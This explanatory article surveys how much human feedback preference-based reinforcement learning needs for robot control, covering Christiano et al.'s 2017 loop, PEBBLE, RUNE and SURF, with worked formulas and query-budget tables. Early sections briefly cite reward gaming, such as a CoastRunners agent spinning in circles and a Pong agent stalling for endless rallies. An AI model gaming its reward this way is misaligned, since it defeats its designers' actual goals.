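# How much human feedback preference-based reinforcement learning needs to control real robots

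## How a robot learns from comparisons, and how feedback is counted

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot using a person's judgements of its behaviour. The person watches two short clips and picks the better one. Software turns hundreds or thousands of these choices into a numerical score for behaviour, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores well.

The method is a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error. At every step the robot observes its situation (the *state*), takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the controller that maps what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. An engineer usually writes the reward function by hand, but in this method the person's answers take its place. Answering takes time, so much research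 since 2017 has tried to reduce the number of answers needed. It is hard to tell from the published numbers how few a physical robot needs, partly because studies count different things and partly because most of the experiments used no answers from people.

### Why rewards for physical tasks are hard to write

A robot needs a sensor to detect what a person can see at a glance, such as whether water went into a glass. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists equipment that earlier robotics groups used: accelerometers to detect that a door had opened, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects. An engineer can simply reward success, but a robot that moves at random may never succeed. Every attempt then scores zero, which gives the robot nothing to learn from. So the reward usually has to be *dense*, meaning a number at every step that rises as the robot gets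 closer to the goal. Someone then has to define "closer" for the task, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg.

Even a reward that looks sensible can go wrong, because the learning algorithm can find behaviour that scores well but that the engineer never intended. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) gives the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the program collected the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire, and crashing into other boats. Demonstrations are an alternative, but few people can demonstrate a movement on a machine with many joints and a body unlike theirs. Comparing clips is easier, because a person only has to recognise the better behaviour.

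### The training loop

The version that later robot work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. It goes round the following loop:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the computer stores what happened.
2. The computer cuts two *segments* from the store. A segment is a short clip, one or two seconds long in this case, which the computer keeps as a sequence of states and actions.
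3. It shows both to a person and asks which is better. One such request is a *query* and the answer is a *label*. The person may also call a tie, or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the system drops the query.
4. A *reward model*, usually a neural network that scores each state and action, is fitted to all the labels so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's scores as the reward.
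6. The robot now behaves differently, which yields new segments to ask about.

The method needs little human feedback because the reward model scores every step the robot takes, while the person judged less than 1% of those steps.

Collecting feedback repeatedly during training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy maximised that part. In the video game Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. A person therefore can't give all the feedback at the start, because some of the useful questions concern behaviour that the robot has not produced yet.

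### From answers to a reward function

Fitting the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the reward model's total over segment $A$, that is, the sum of its scores for every state and action in the clip. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

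Suppose $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1. The formula gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or a 73% chance that the person picks $A$. A gap of 2 would raise the chance to 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

Training compares these predictions with the labels through the *cross-entropy loss*. With $y = 1$ when the person chose $A$, $y = 0$ when the person chose $B$, and $y = 0.5$ for a tie, each label contributes

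$$-\big[\,y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \ln P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

and the fitting procedure adjusts the network to make the total small. In the example, if the person picks $A$ the loss is 0.31, and if the person picks $B$ it is 1.31. The pressure on the gap between the two scores is the difference between the prediction and the answer, so 0.27 in the expected case and 0.73 in the unexpected one. An answer that contradicts the model moves it almost three times as far as one that agrees. (Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, a first step towards modelling mistakes.)

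Each label applies to a whole clip, but the reward model has to score single steps. If a walking robot stumbles in the middle of an otherwise good clip, the answer "A" doesn't identify the stumble, and the model can locate it only through many other comparisons, some with stumbles and some without. A single answer also doesn't show how much better $A$ was. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) addresses this by letting the teacher give any value between 0 and 1.

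### What the 2017 system cost, and why

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human queries each, and came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task took 3 to 5 seconds per query. The team also taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 queries in under an hour. However, each human-feedback result on the eight tasks came from a single training run. An author supplied the labels for two of those tasks, and the authors labeled the backflip queries.

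The system used *on-policy* learning, in which each update to the policy uses only behaviour that the current policy has just produced. The computer then discards that experience and collects more. This avoids training on outdated scores, because the reward model keeps changing during training and old experience was scored by an earlier version of it. But it is wasteful, because the robot has to produce a very large amount of new behaviour.

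Discarding old experience seems to use up human effort mostly by making training longer, even though the system keeps the labels. As the policy changes, the robot reaches situations the reward model has never scored, and people have to keep answering questions about them. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues attribute the 2017 method's poor feedback efficiency to the amount of experience it needs. Their method keeps the old experience and recomputes its rewards, or *relabels* it, whenever the reward model changes. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), provides a fairly clean test of this explanation. They gave an on-policy method the same exploratory warm-up and the same rule for choosing questions as PEBBLE, and PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, with the largest gains in manipulation.

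### Scripted teachers and simulated benchmarks

In that last comparison, all the answers came from a program called a *scripted teacher*. It uses the *ground-truth reward*, the benchmark's own reward function, which is hidden from the learner. Given two segments, it adds up the true reward over each and picks the one with the larger sum. In its basic form, it always picks one and makes no mistakes.

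Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most preference research in robotics uses such an oracle instead of people because of the cost, and involves people mainly in qualitative demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift a leg. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of the literature from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than the authors.

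Researchers use scripted teachers partly because human labelling would take too long. The PEBBLE experiments averaged ten training runs for each curve on a graph, with up to 1,400 queries per run on the walking tasks. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per query, labelling for one curve at that maximum would take 12 to 19 hours, and a paper contains dozens of curves. Researchers also can't look up a person's reward function, so they can't compute how well the finished policy satisfies it. A scripted teacher answers queries using a known reward function, which researchers can also use to score the policy.

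Two collections of simulated tasks supply most of these functions. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) provides continuous control tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine. Preference researchers mostly use its locomotion tasks, which involve a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged walker. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps and the total score falls between 0 and 1,000, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), which makes results comparable across tasks. *Meta-World* (2019) contains 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its designers meant it for studying robots that learn many tasks at once, but preference researchers typically train on one task at a time and report how often the arm succeeds.

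*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes Meta-World's rewards as dense and dependent on distances to goal locations. Such rewards give the scripted teacher an advantage over a person. If the arm misses the drawer handle by twelve centimetres in one clip and eleven in another, the scripted teacher always ranks the clips correctly, while a person would probably call it a tie. Early in training, when the robot fails at everything, a large share of the queries may be this close.

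A program that never errs can also be a worse source of information about how strong a preference is. If people choose $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can recover a gap of 1 from that frequency. If the teacher chooses $A$ every time, any positive gap fits and a larger one always fits better, so the model can learn only which option is preferred. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier arguments that the absence of noise can get in the way of learning true preferences.

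Results from scripted teachers seem to be a tolerable guide to what people would achieve on many tasks and a poor one on some, and it's not obvious how to tell in advance which kind of task one has. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged "Ant". People did better there, apparently because their instructions told them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of teacher when the policy learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. Over seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Two datasets of a walking robot account for the whole gap, with the score on one of them falling from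 108.1 with the scripted teacher to 90.8 with people. Over the other five, the two kinds of teacher did equally well on average.

People also disagree with the ground-truth reward for reasons other than carelessness. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) illustrates a kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower true return, even though the returns were shown on screen, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. A scripted teacher would count those answers as errors, but they may be the answers one wants for a robot that has to work around people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, also criticise the field's reliance on scripted teachers because none exists for a new task. A scripted teacher needs the ground-truth reward, and anyone who had that reward for a task in a real kitchen would not need to learn it from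 preferences.

### Queries, human minutes and robot steps

Papers on this subject often claim to be "efficient", and the word covers three separate costs.

Papers most often report feedback as a number of queries. The *feedback budget* is the total number of queries allowed in a training run, and *feedback efficiency* is how well the policy performs for a given budget.

The time a person spends giving feedback depends on the number of queries and how long each takes to answer. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 queries take between 35 minutes and an hour. The largest budget in the PEBBLE experiments, used for two of the harder Meta-World tasks, was 50,000 queries. Answering that many at the same pace would take a person 42 to 69 hours, and Cao and colleagues suspect that fatigue raises the error rate well before that. Fewer queries do not necessarily take less time. Christiano and colleagues found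 that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and that beyond a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. A researcher can therefore halve the number of queries by showing longer clips and still save the labeller very little time.

The third quantity to count is robot steps, the amount of behaviour the machine has to produce. *Sample efficiency* refers to performance for a given number of steps. Steps are cheap in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that each run of their Atari experiments cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Their schedule for simulated robots halved the initial rate of questions only after two million steps. A physical robot making, say, twenty decisions a second would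 need about 28 hours of uninterrupted motion to take that many steps, not counting time spent resetting it after falls or replacing parts.

Steps also determine how long a person waits between rounds of questions, which the label count does not include. On the walker, a person using PEBBLE with a budget of 1,400 queries answers 140 questions, and then the robot practises for 20,000 steps before the next round. With a real robot making twenty decisions a second, the person would answer questions for 7 to 12 minutes, wait for 17 minutes, and repeat this ten times.

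Researchers can reduce the number of human queries by using more robot time. Muslimani and Taylor have the robot move at random for 50,000 steps, label all of that behaviour with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on it before the first query. This step needs no human feedback, but the random movement would take about 40 minutes at the rate assumed above. Compared with four existing preference methods on nine simulated tasks, with a scripted teacher and equal feedback budgets, the method learned significantly better in 23 of 36 cases and significantly worse in none.

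### Which pairs to ask about

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so 700 answers carry at most 700 bits. Allowing ties raises the limit to about 1.6 bits per answer. Most answers carry less than the limit. If the reward model already gives $A$ a 99% chance of being preferred, the person's confirmation adds almost no information. Queries are therefore worth choosing carefully, and three rules for doing so are common.

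- *Uniform sampling* picks pairs of segments at random from the stored behaviour.
- *Disagreement sampling* trains several reward models on the labels and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
- *Entropy sampling* asks about the pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50:50.

Disagreement sampling and entropy sampling treat a pair of identical clips differently. Every reward model predicts 50:50 for the pair, so entropy sampling ranks it as highly as possible, while disagreement sampling ranks it low because the models agree. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the ideal quantity to maximise is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. Identical clips score zero because the person can't tell them apart either. Disagreement sampling roughly approximates this whole difference, whereas entropy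 sampling approximates only the robot's uncertainty.

In practice the distinction has mattered less than one might expect. *B-Pref* found that both rules beat random choice on the four-legged walker, even though they drew more ties from the scripted teacher. Ties still train the reward model to give two clips the same score. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, neither rule beat random choice on the easier walker and cheetah tasks, and Christiano and colleagues found tasks on which disagreement sampling did worse than random choice.

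## PEBBLE: exploring before the first question and relabelling old experience

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel developed at the University of California, Berkeley, changes the 2017 training loop in two places. The robot explores on its own before anyone answers a question, and the learning algorithm keeps all the robot's experience instead of discarding it. Researchers have since built many methods on PEBBLE or compared their own with it, so its query counts have become the usual baseline.

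### The algorithm

1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps with no task. It earns reward only for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The computer selects a batch of clip pairs from the stored behaviour, and the teacher labels them.
3. The computer fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. The reward model consists of three neural networks with different random starting values, and each gives scores between −1 and 1.
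4. The reward model rescores every step in the store, including the steps from the exploration phase.
5. The robot practises for a few thousand steps. The learning algorithm improves the policy throughout, using random samples from the whole store.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the feedback budget runs out. The robot then goes on practising with the last reward model.

Step 1 is the *unsupervised pre-training*, and step 4 is the *relabelling*. A physical robot making twenty decisions a second would take a little over eight minutes to complete the exploration phase.

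### A reward for unfamiliar states

The exploration phase should spread the robot's visits over as many different states as possible. *Entropy* measures this spread:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. A robot that keeps returning to the same few states has low entropy. Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, but the distance between stored states gives an estimate. Suppose the store holds $N$ states, and the $k$-th nearest one to $s$ lies at distance $d$. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ then contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density is roughly $k/N$ divided by the ball's volume. In $q$ dimensions the volume grows as $d^q$, which makes $-\log p(s)$ equal to $q \log d$ plus terms that don't depend on $d$. Lee and colleagues drop the constants and use the logarithm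 as the reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state.

Suppose a robot hand moves along a line, with stored positions at 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm, and let $k = 3$. If the hand moves to 12.5 cm, its third-nearest neighbour is 1.5 cm away and the reward is $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. If it moves to 30 cm, the third-nearest neighbour is 19 cm away and the reward is 2.94, so the robot learns to go to 30 cm. One visit there reduces the reward for returning only to 2.89. But once the stored positions include 29, 30 and 31 cm, the third-nearest neighbour of 30 cm is only 1 cm away and the reward is zero, so the robot has to look elsewhere.

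The logarithm stops very distant states from dominating. Doubling the distance adds 0.69 to the reward, whether the distance goes from 1 cm to 2 cm or from 20 cm to 40 cm. The software also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps the reward's scale steady as the store fills.

This exploration makes the first queries more useful. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so a simulated walker collapses and twitches. Any two clips of this look alike, and a person asked which is better can only guess or call a tie. After the exploration phase, the store contains more varied behaviour, perhaps rolling, kneeling and kicking. If one clip shows the walker on its knees and another shows it on its back, the person can easily choose, and that choice gives the reward model information about posture that stays useful for the rest of training. The labels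 also cover more of the states that the robot will pass through later, so the reward model has to extrapolate less.

### Why old rewards mislead the learner

PEBBLE trains the policy with *soft actor-critic*, an off-policy algorithm, meaning it can learn from behaviour that earlier policies produced. The algorithm stores each step as a *transition*, consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. For each transition, the critic trains towards a target equal to the stored reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. (The full formula also includes a bonus for keeping actions somewhat random.) The policy then shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest.

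With an ordinary reward function the stored number stays correct forever. With a reward model it can become wrong after the next round of questions. Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, and the early reward model has seen few clips in which the gripper touches the handle. The computer stores this transition:

- before relabelling: (gripper above the handle, move down, gripper on the handle, **−0.2**)
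- after relabelling: (gripper above the handle, move down, gripper on the handle, **0.6**)

Relabelling changes only the reward, because the recorded action and next state are what actually happened. We can see the effect by comparing this action with hovering above the handle, assuming the critic assigns the next state a value of 5 in both cases.

| Action | Old reward | Critic's target | New reward | Critic's target |
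|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move down onto the handle | −0.2 | 4.75 | 0.6 | 5.55 |
| Hover above the handle | 0.3 | 5.25 | 0.0 | 4.95 |

Trained on the old rewards, the critic rates hovering above the alternatives. The teacher's answers have since corrected the reward model, but the store still contains the old scores. New transitions arrive with the new scores, so the critic trains on conflicting rewards for the same action, and its estimate settles between them. The old transitions outnumber the new ones for a long time, which delays the effect of the teacher's latest answers.

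On-policy methods avoid the problem by throwing old transitions away. PEBBLE instead keeps them and uses the updated reward model to recompute the reward for every stored state and action. This takes some computation but no robot or human time.

Relabelling also turns the exploratory steps into ordinary training data. These 10,000 steps initially have only novelty rewards, which are unrelated to the task, but they receive task rewards after the first round of labels. An on-policy learner can start from the policy that exploration produced, but it can't learn from the stored steps.

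### Walking tasks with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with *Preference PPO*, their own version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a newer on-policy algorithm than those in the original work. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each curve averaged ten training runs. On the simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, PEBBLE used 1,400, 700 or 400 queries, and Preference PPO used 2,100 or 1,400.

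With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO failed to match proximal policy optimisation trained on the true reward, even with more queries. It makes sense to compare each method with its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, because the two algorithms perform differently even when the reward is perfect. But the comparison doesn't show why PEBBLE did better, because PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in its exploration phase, its learning algorithm and its rule for choosing questions (entropy sampling for PEBBLE, disagreement sampling for Preference PPO). Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its performance on the walker and the quadruped.

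A set of ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, gives more detail. All of them used the quadruped.

- Relabelling improved performance significantly.
- Adding pre-training to relabelling gave faster learning and a higher final score.
- Entropy sampling and disagreement sampling both beat random choice.
- Clips of many steps were more informative than single steps, probably because a longer clip shows the context of a movement.

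The quadruped is the hardest of the three walking tasks. The other gains, like the advantage of the sampling rules, may not carry over to the two easier tasks.

PEBBLE needs much less robot practice than the older method, but its largest walking budget, 1,400 queries, is twice the 700 human queries that Christiano and colleagues used on their simulated robots, although the tasks and the standard of success were different. Each query on the walker shows two 50-step clips, so 1,400 queries come to 140,000 steps of behaviour. The robot takes only about 200,000 steps while the questions last, so the teacher sees up to 70% of what it does in that period. People in the 2017 experiments judged less than 1%.

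### How many queries the robot arm needed

Robot arm tasks took far more queries than walking. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated arm on six Meta-World tasks, varying the starting and goal positions, and again used a scripted teacher and ten runs per curve. PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on every task, and it beat Preference PPO, which received at least as many queries.

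Later papers cite PEBBLE's cost as 2,500 queries for opening a window, 25,000 for opening a drawer, or up to 50,000. These figures come from different tasks and don't conflict. Lee and colleagues give the budgets by group of tasks:

| Simulated tasks | Total queries | Queries per round | Robot steps between rounds | Steps per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 40, 70 or 140 | 20,000 | 50 |
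| Quadruped | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 20, 35 or 70 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 | 64 | 2,400 | 10 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 | 10 |

PEBBLE's smallest budget for the group of tasks that includes Window Open is 2,500 queries. For the pair that includes Drawer Open, the smaller of the two budgets is 25,000, and the largest budget in any experiment is 50,000. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, cite 25,000 for Drawer Open. They also set their own budget for each task at about a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum, which gave 2,500 queries for Sweep Into and 1,000 for Drawer Open. Those budgets imply PEBBLE maximums of about 50,000 and 20,000, so 25,000 seems to be the relevant figure for Drawer Open.

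None of these numbers is a minimum. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran unmodified PEBBLE on Drawer Open with 5,000 queries instead of 25,000, and the arm succeeded 94% of the time. Their clips were 50 steps long instead of 10. With two clips per query, both setups add up to 500,000 steps of behaviour, so a person would answer a fifth as many queries but have just as much to watch.

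Other teams also moved to longer clips. Hejna and Sadigh used 25-step clips and more frequent feedback, and found that these changes improved both PEBBLE and their own method. *SURF* (2022), which improves on PEBBLE by learning more from each label, used 50-step clips and budgets of 400 to 10,000 queries on Meta-World. Query counts from papers with different clip lengths are not directly comparable.

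The rule for choosing questions mattered on some of the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues found little difference between the rules on Drawer Close and Window Open, which are fairly easy. On the other four tasks, entropy and disagreement sampling generally did better than random choice.

### What people taught it

The authors also served as human teachers, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a simulated cart to swing a pole and the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries each, and a simulated quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. They could also choose which leg it waved, or which way a robot spun, so their answers were clearly steering the behaviour.

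The remaining trial addressed a fault in the benchmark's reward, which gave a walker the maximum score for walking on one leg. PEBBLE used 200 human queries to train the walker to use both legs. A scripted teacher could not have taught this, because it would have ranked the one-legged gait as highly as the benchmark does.

Fifty queries for a backflip is far fewer than the 900 that Christiano and colleagues used, but it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to PEBBLE. Neither team could measure the quality of the result, and Lee and colleagues did not teach the same behaviour with Preference PPO for comparison. The teachers also knew exactly what they wanted and how the system worked.

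The smaller human budgets aren't directly comparable to the 1,400 scripted queries for walking, because the two sets of experiments used different standards for success. In a scripted run, the policy's score has to reach that of a learner with the true reward, which means getting the speed and posture right at every step, whereas in a human trial the video has to look right to the person who trained the policy. A robot that has to push a block to within a few centimetres of a mark faces a standard closer to the scripted one.

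None of these experiments involved a physical robot. Hejna and Sadigh later ran PEBBLE policies on a physical Franka Panda arm, as did *Residual Reward Models*, but both trained the policies in simulation with scripted labels. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) had already used human preferences to train a physical robot before PEBBLE existed. A human operator answered just 10 queries during the first four hours of an eight-hour session, and the robot learned a manipulation task from camera images about as well as with a hand-designed reward. The robot learned by itself how many steps separate one situation from another, so the operator's answers only had to identify the goal. This approach suits tasks that end in a recognisable state, but it couldn't teach a gait, which is judged by the movement itself.

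### Whether pre-training helps robot arms

Lee and colleagues' evidence for pre-training comes from walking robots. They tested PEBBLE without pre-training on the quadruped, but not on any of the arm tasks. The exploration phase also improved Preference PPO on the quadruped and the walker.

Hejna and Sadigh tried pre-training on arm tasks and found that it "did not offer a large improvement in robotics environments", so they left it out of all their experiments, including those with PEBBLE as the baseline. They suggest that a walking robot can cover a good portion of its possible states quickly, while an arm has to reach a particular object and then interact with it. This seems plausible, because the exploration reward favours novelty, and an arm can find novel states for a long time by moving through empty air. If the task is to open a drawer, every clip shows the drawer shut until the arm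 happens to bump into it. The teacher then has varied clips to compare, but none shows the most important part of the task. However, Hejna and Sadigh mention the finding only in a passage on training settings and give no figures for it.

*Residual Reward Models* provides a second piece of evidence, which partly conflicts with the first and suggests that pre-training does help an arm early in training. Its method adds a learned correction to a rough initial reward and skips pre-training, since the rough reward already guides the robot's first movements. In one test on a simulated arm, the researchers set the rough reward to zero, which made the method nearly the same as PEBBLE without pre-training. This version fell behind PEBBLE at first, which the researchers attribute to the missing exploration phase.

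Exploratory pre-training can't explain PEBBLE's large lead over Preference PPO on arm tasks in the *B-Pref* benchmark, because Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same pre-training.

These results suggest that pre-training is worthwhile for a walking robot and optional for an arm. It may also be undesirable on a physical arm, because a robot rewarded for reaching unfamiliar positions will eventually run into the table, its own cables or the camera.

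Unlabelled experience can also help the reward model directly. In 2023 Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple first trained part of the reward model on how the robot's states and actions lead to later states, which requires no human answers. On the same three kinds of walking robot, their method then performed as well with 50 labels as existing approaches did with 500.

### Exploring during training: RUNE

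PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the first label arrives, so the labels can't influence where the robot looks. Liang and colleagues, from the same university, proposed a way to continue exploring throughout training, which they called RUNE (Reward UNcertainty for Exploration). It uses the fact that PEBBLE already trains three reward models. Where the labels have settled what a state and action are worth, the three give similar scores. Where they haven't, the scores differ. RUNE rewards the robot for going to the places where they differ:

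$$r^{\text{total}} = r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \, r_{\text{std}}$$

Here $r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the three scores and $r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation. If the models score one action 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, both average 0.3, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05, so the first action receives 0.30 and the second 0.31. This small bonus mainly affects the choice between actions with similar average scores.

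The weight shrinks by a fixed proportion at every training step. With the middle of the three decay rates that Liang and colleagues tried, it halves about every 6,900 steps, so the robot gradually explores less and focuses on the task. The bonus itself also shrinks as labels accumulate and the three models' predictions converge. The bonus and the main reward both become outdated when the models change, so RUNE relabels them. RUNE also keeps PEBBLE's initial exploration phase, which it runs for 9,000 steps.

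RUNE changes which clips the robot produces, while disagreement sampling uses a similar signal to choose among clips it has already produced.

Liang and colleagues tested it on Meta-World with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per condition. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
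| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

On most tasks RUNE did as well with half the queries as PEBBLE did with all of them. The differences are consistent in direction, but the evidence for several of them is weak. On Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, PEBBLE's 80% has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what five runs give if four succeed completely and one fails completely. A single unlucky run could therefore explain the entire gap between 80% and 100%. The same is true of Door Close with 500 queries.

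Other results support RUNE less directly. On Window Close, cutting queries per round from 50 to 10 sharply reduced PEBBLE's final success rate but not RUNE's. On Door Open, RUNE's reward model was closer to the true reward, by a measure that compares reward functions independently of any policy. With 20,000 queries, RUNE also raised Preference PPO's success rate on Button Press from 46% to 64%.

Liang and colleagues also tried PEBBLE with three older exploration bonuses, including the state entropy bonus that PEBBLE uses in its first phase. All three made the arm learn faster when applied throughout training, although RUNE did better still. Novelty rewards therefore seem to help robot arms, and the weakness of pre-training may be its timing. An arm that has only just started to move has 10,000 steps to find the object, and then the bonus ends. This is a guess, because none of these studies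 directly compared a bonus limited to pre-training with one applied throughout.

RUNE's exploration method has not become standard. *PB²* (2025) explores with a population of policies and uses both PEBBLE and RUNE as baselines, with budgets as low as 4 to 20 queries on simple navigation tasks. *SENIOR* (2025) uses preferences to guide exploration and also includes RUNE as a baseline. In its experiments, PEBBLE has between 250 and 1,000 queries on six Meta-World tasks. The budget for Window Open is 250 queries, a tenth of the smallest that Lee and colleagues used for that task, though the clips in *SENIOR* are five times as long.

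## SURF: guessed labels and cropped clips

RUNE needs fewer questions because it sends the robot to more useful places. *SURF*, a method that Jongjin Park and colleagues built on PEBBLE, tries to train a better reward model from the same answers, without changing how the robot explores.

SURF also trains on behaviour that nobody has judged. A store of 100,000 steps contains 2,000 separate 50-step clips, which make about two million pairs. A teacher might label a few hundred of these. SURF trains on some of the remaining pairs by using the reward model's predictions as their labels. It also crops the clips at random, so that each label applies to many slightly different pairs.

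### Guessing the missing labels

A label that the reward model supplies for an unjudged pair is a *pseudo-label*. The technique comes from image recognition, where photographs are plentiful and labels are expensive. SURF applies it after each round of questions:

1. The computer draws unjudged pairs at random from the store. It draws 10 for every pair the teacher labels, or 100 if the total feedback budget is below 1,000.
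2. The reward model predicts which clip in each pair the teacher would prefer.
3. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the prediction becomes the pair's label. Otherwise the computer ignores the pair.
4. The computer trains the reward model on the teacher's labels and the pseudo-labels together.

With a budget of 400 queries, the teacher answers ten questions in each of 40 rounds, and the computer draws 40,000 unjudged pairs. The combined loss is

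$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[p > \tau] \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

Both losses are the cross-entropy loss from the original method. The first uses the teacher's label and the second uses the guess. The bracketed term equals 1 when $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the clip it favours, exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 on all tasks where the robot receives joint angles and positions instead of images.

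Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah, and at 0.99 for the other tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two clips' total scores, so a pair passes when

$$\Delta > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

This gives $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for the lower threshold and $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ for the higher one. Neither gap is very large, because the totals cover about 50 steps, each scored between −1 and 1. An average difference of 0.09 per step is enough to pass the lower threshold, and 0.14 is enough to pass the higher one.

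A single pseudo-label has very little effect on the reward model. A pseudo-label predicted with 99% confidence puts a pressure of at most 0.01 on the gap between the two scores, compared with 0.27 for the expected answer in the earlier example. Pseudo-labels probably matter because each training batch contains four unjudged pairs for every labelled one. Trimming also strengthens their effect, because the labels are predicted from the full clips but the reward model trains on trimmed versions, for which its predictions may be less confident.

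### Trimming the clips

*Temporal cropping* starts with two 60-step clips. The computer picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, and keeps the original label. The two stretches can start at different points but must be the same length, because the reward model adds up the scores of every step. If every step scored 0.5, a 55-step clip would beat a 45-step clip by 5 points for being longer, and the formula would give it a 99% chance of being preferred.

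One labelled pair yields 1,441 different trimmed pairs. They overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 1,441 answers would, but they make the reward model less likely to rely on details that fall at one specific step.

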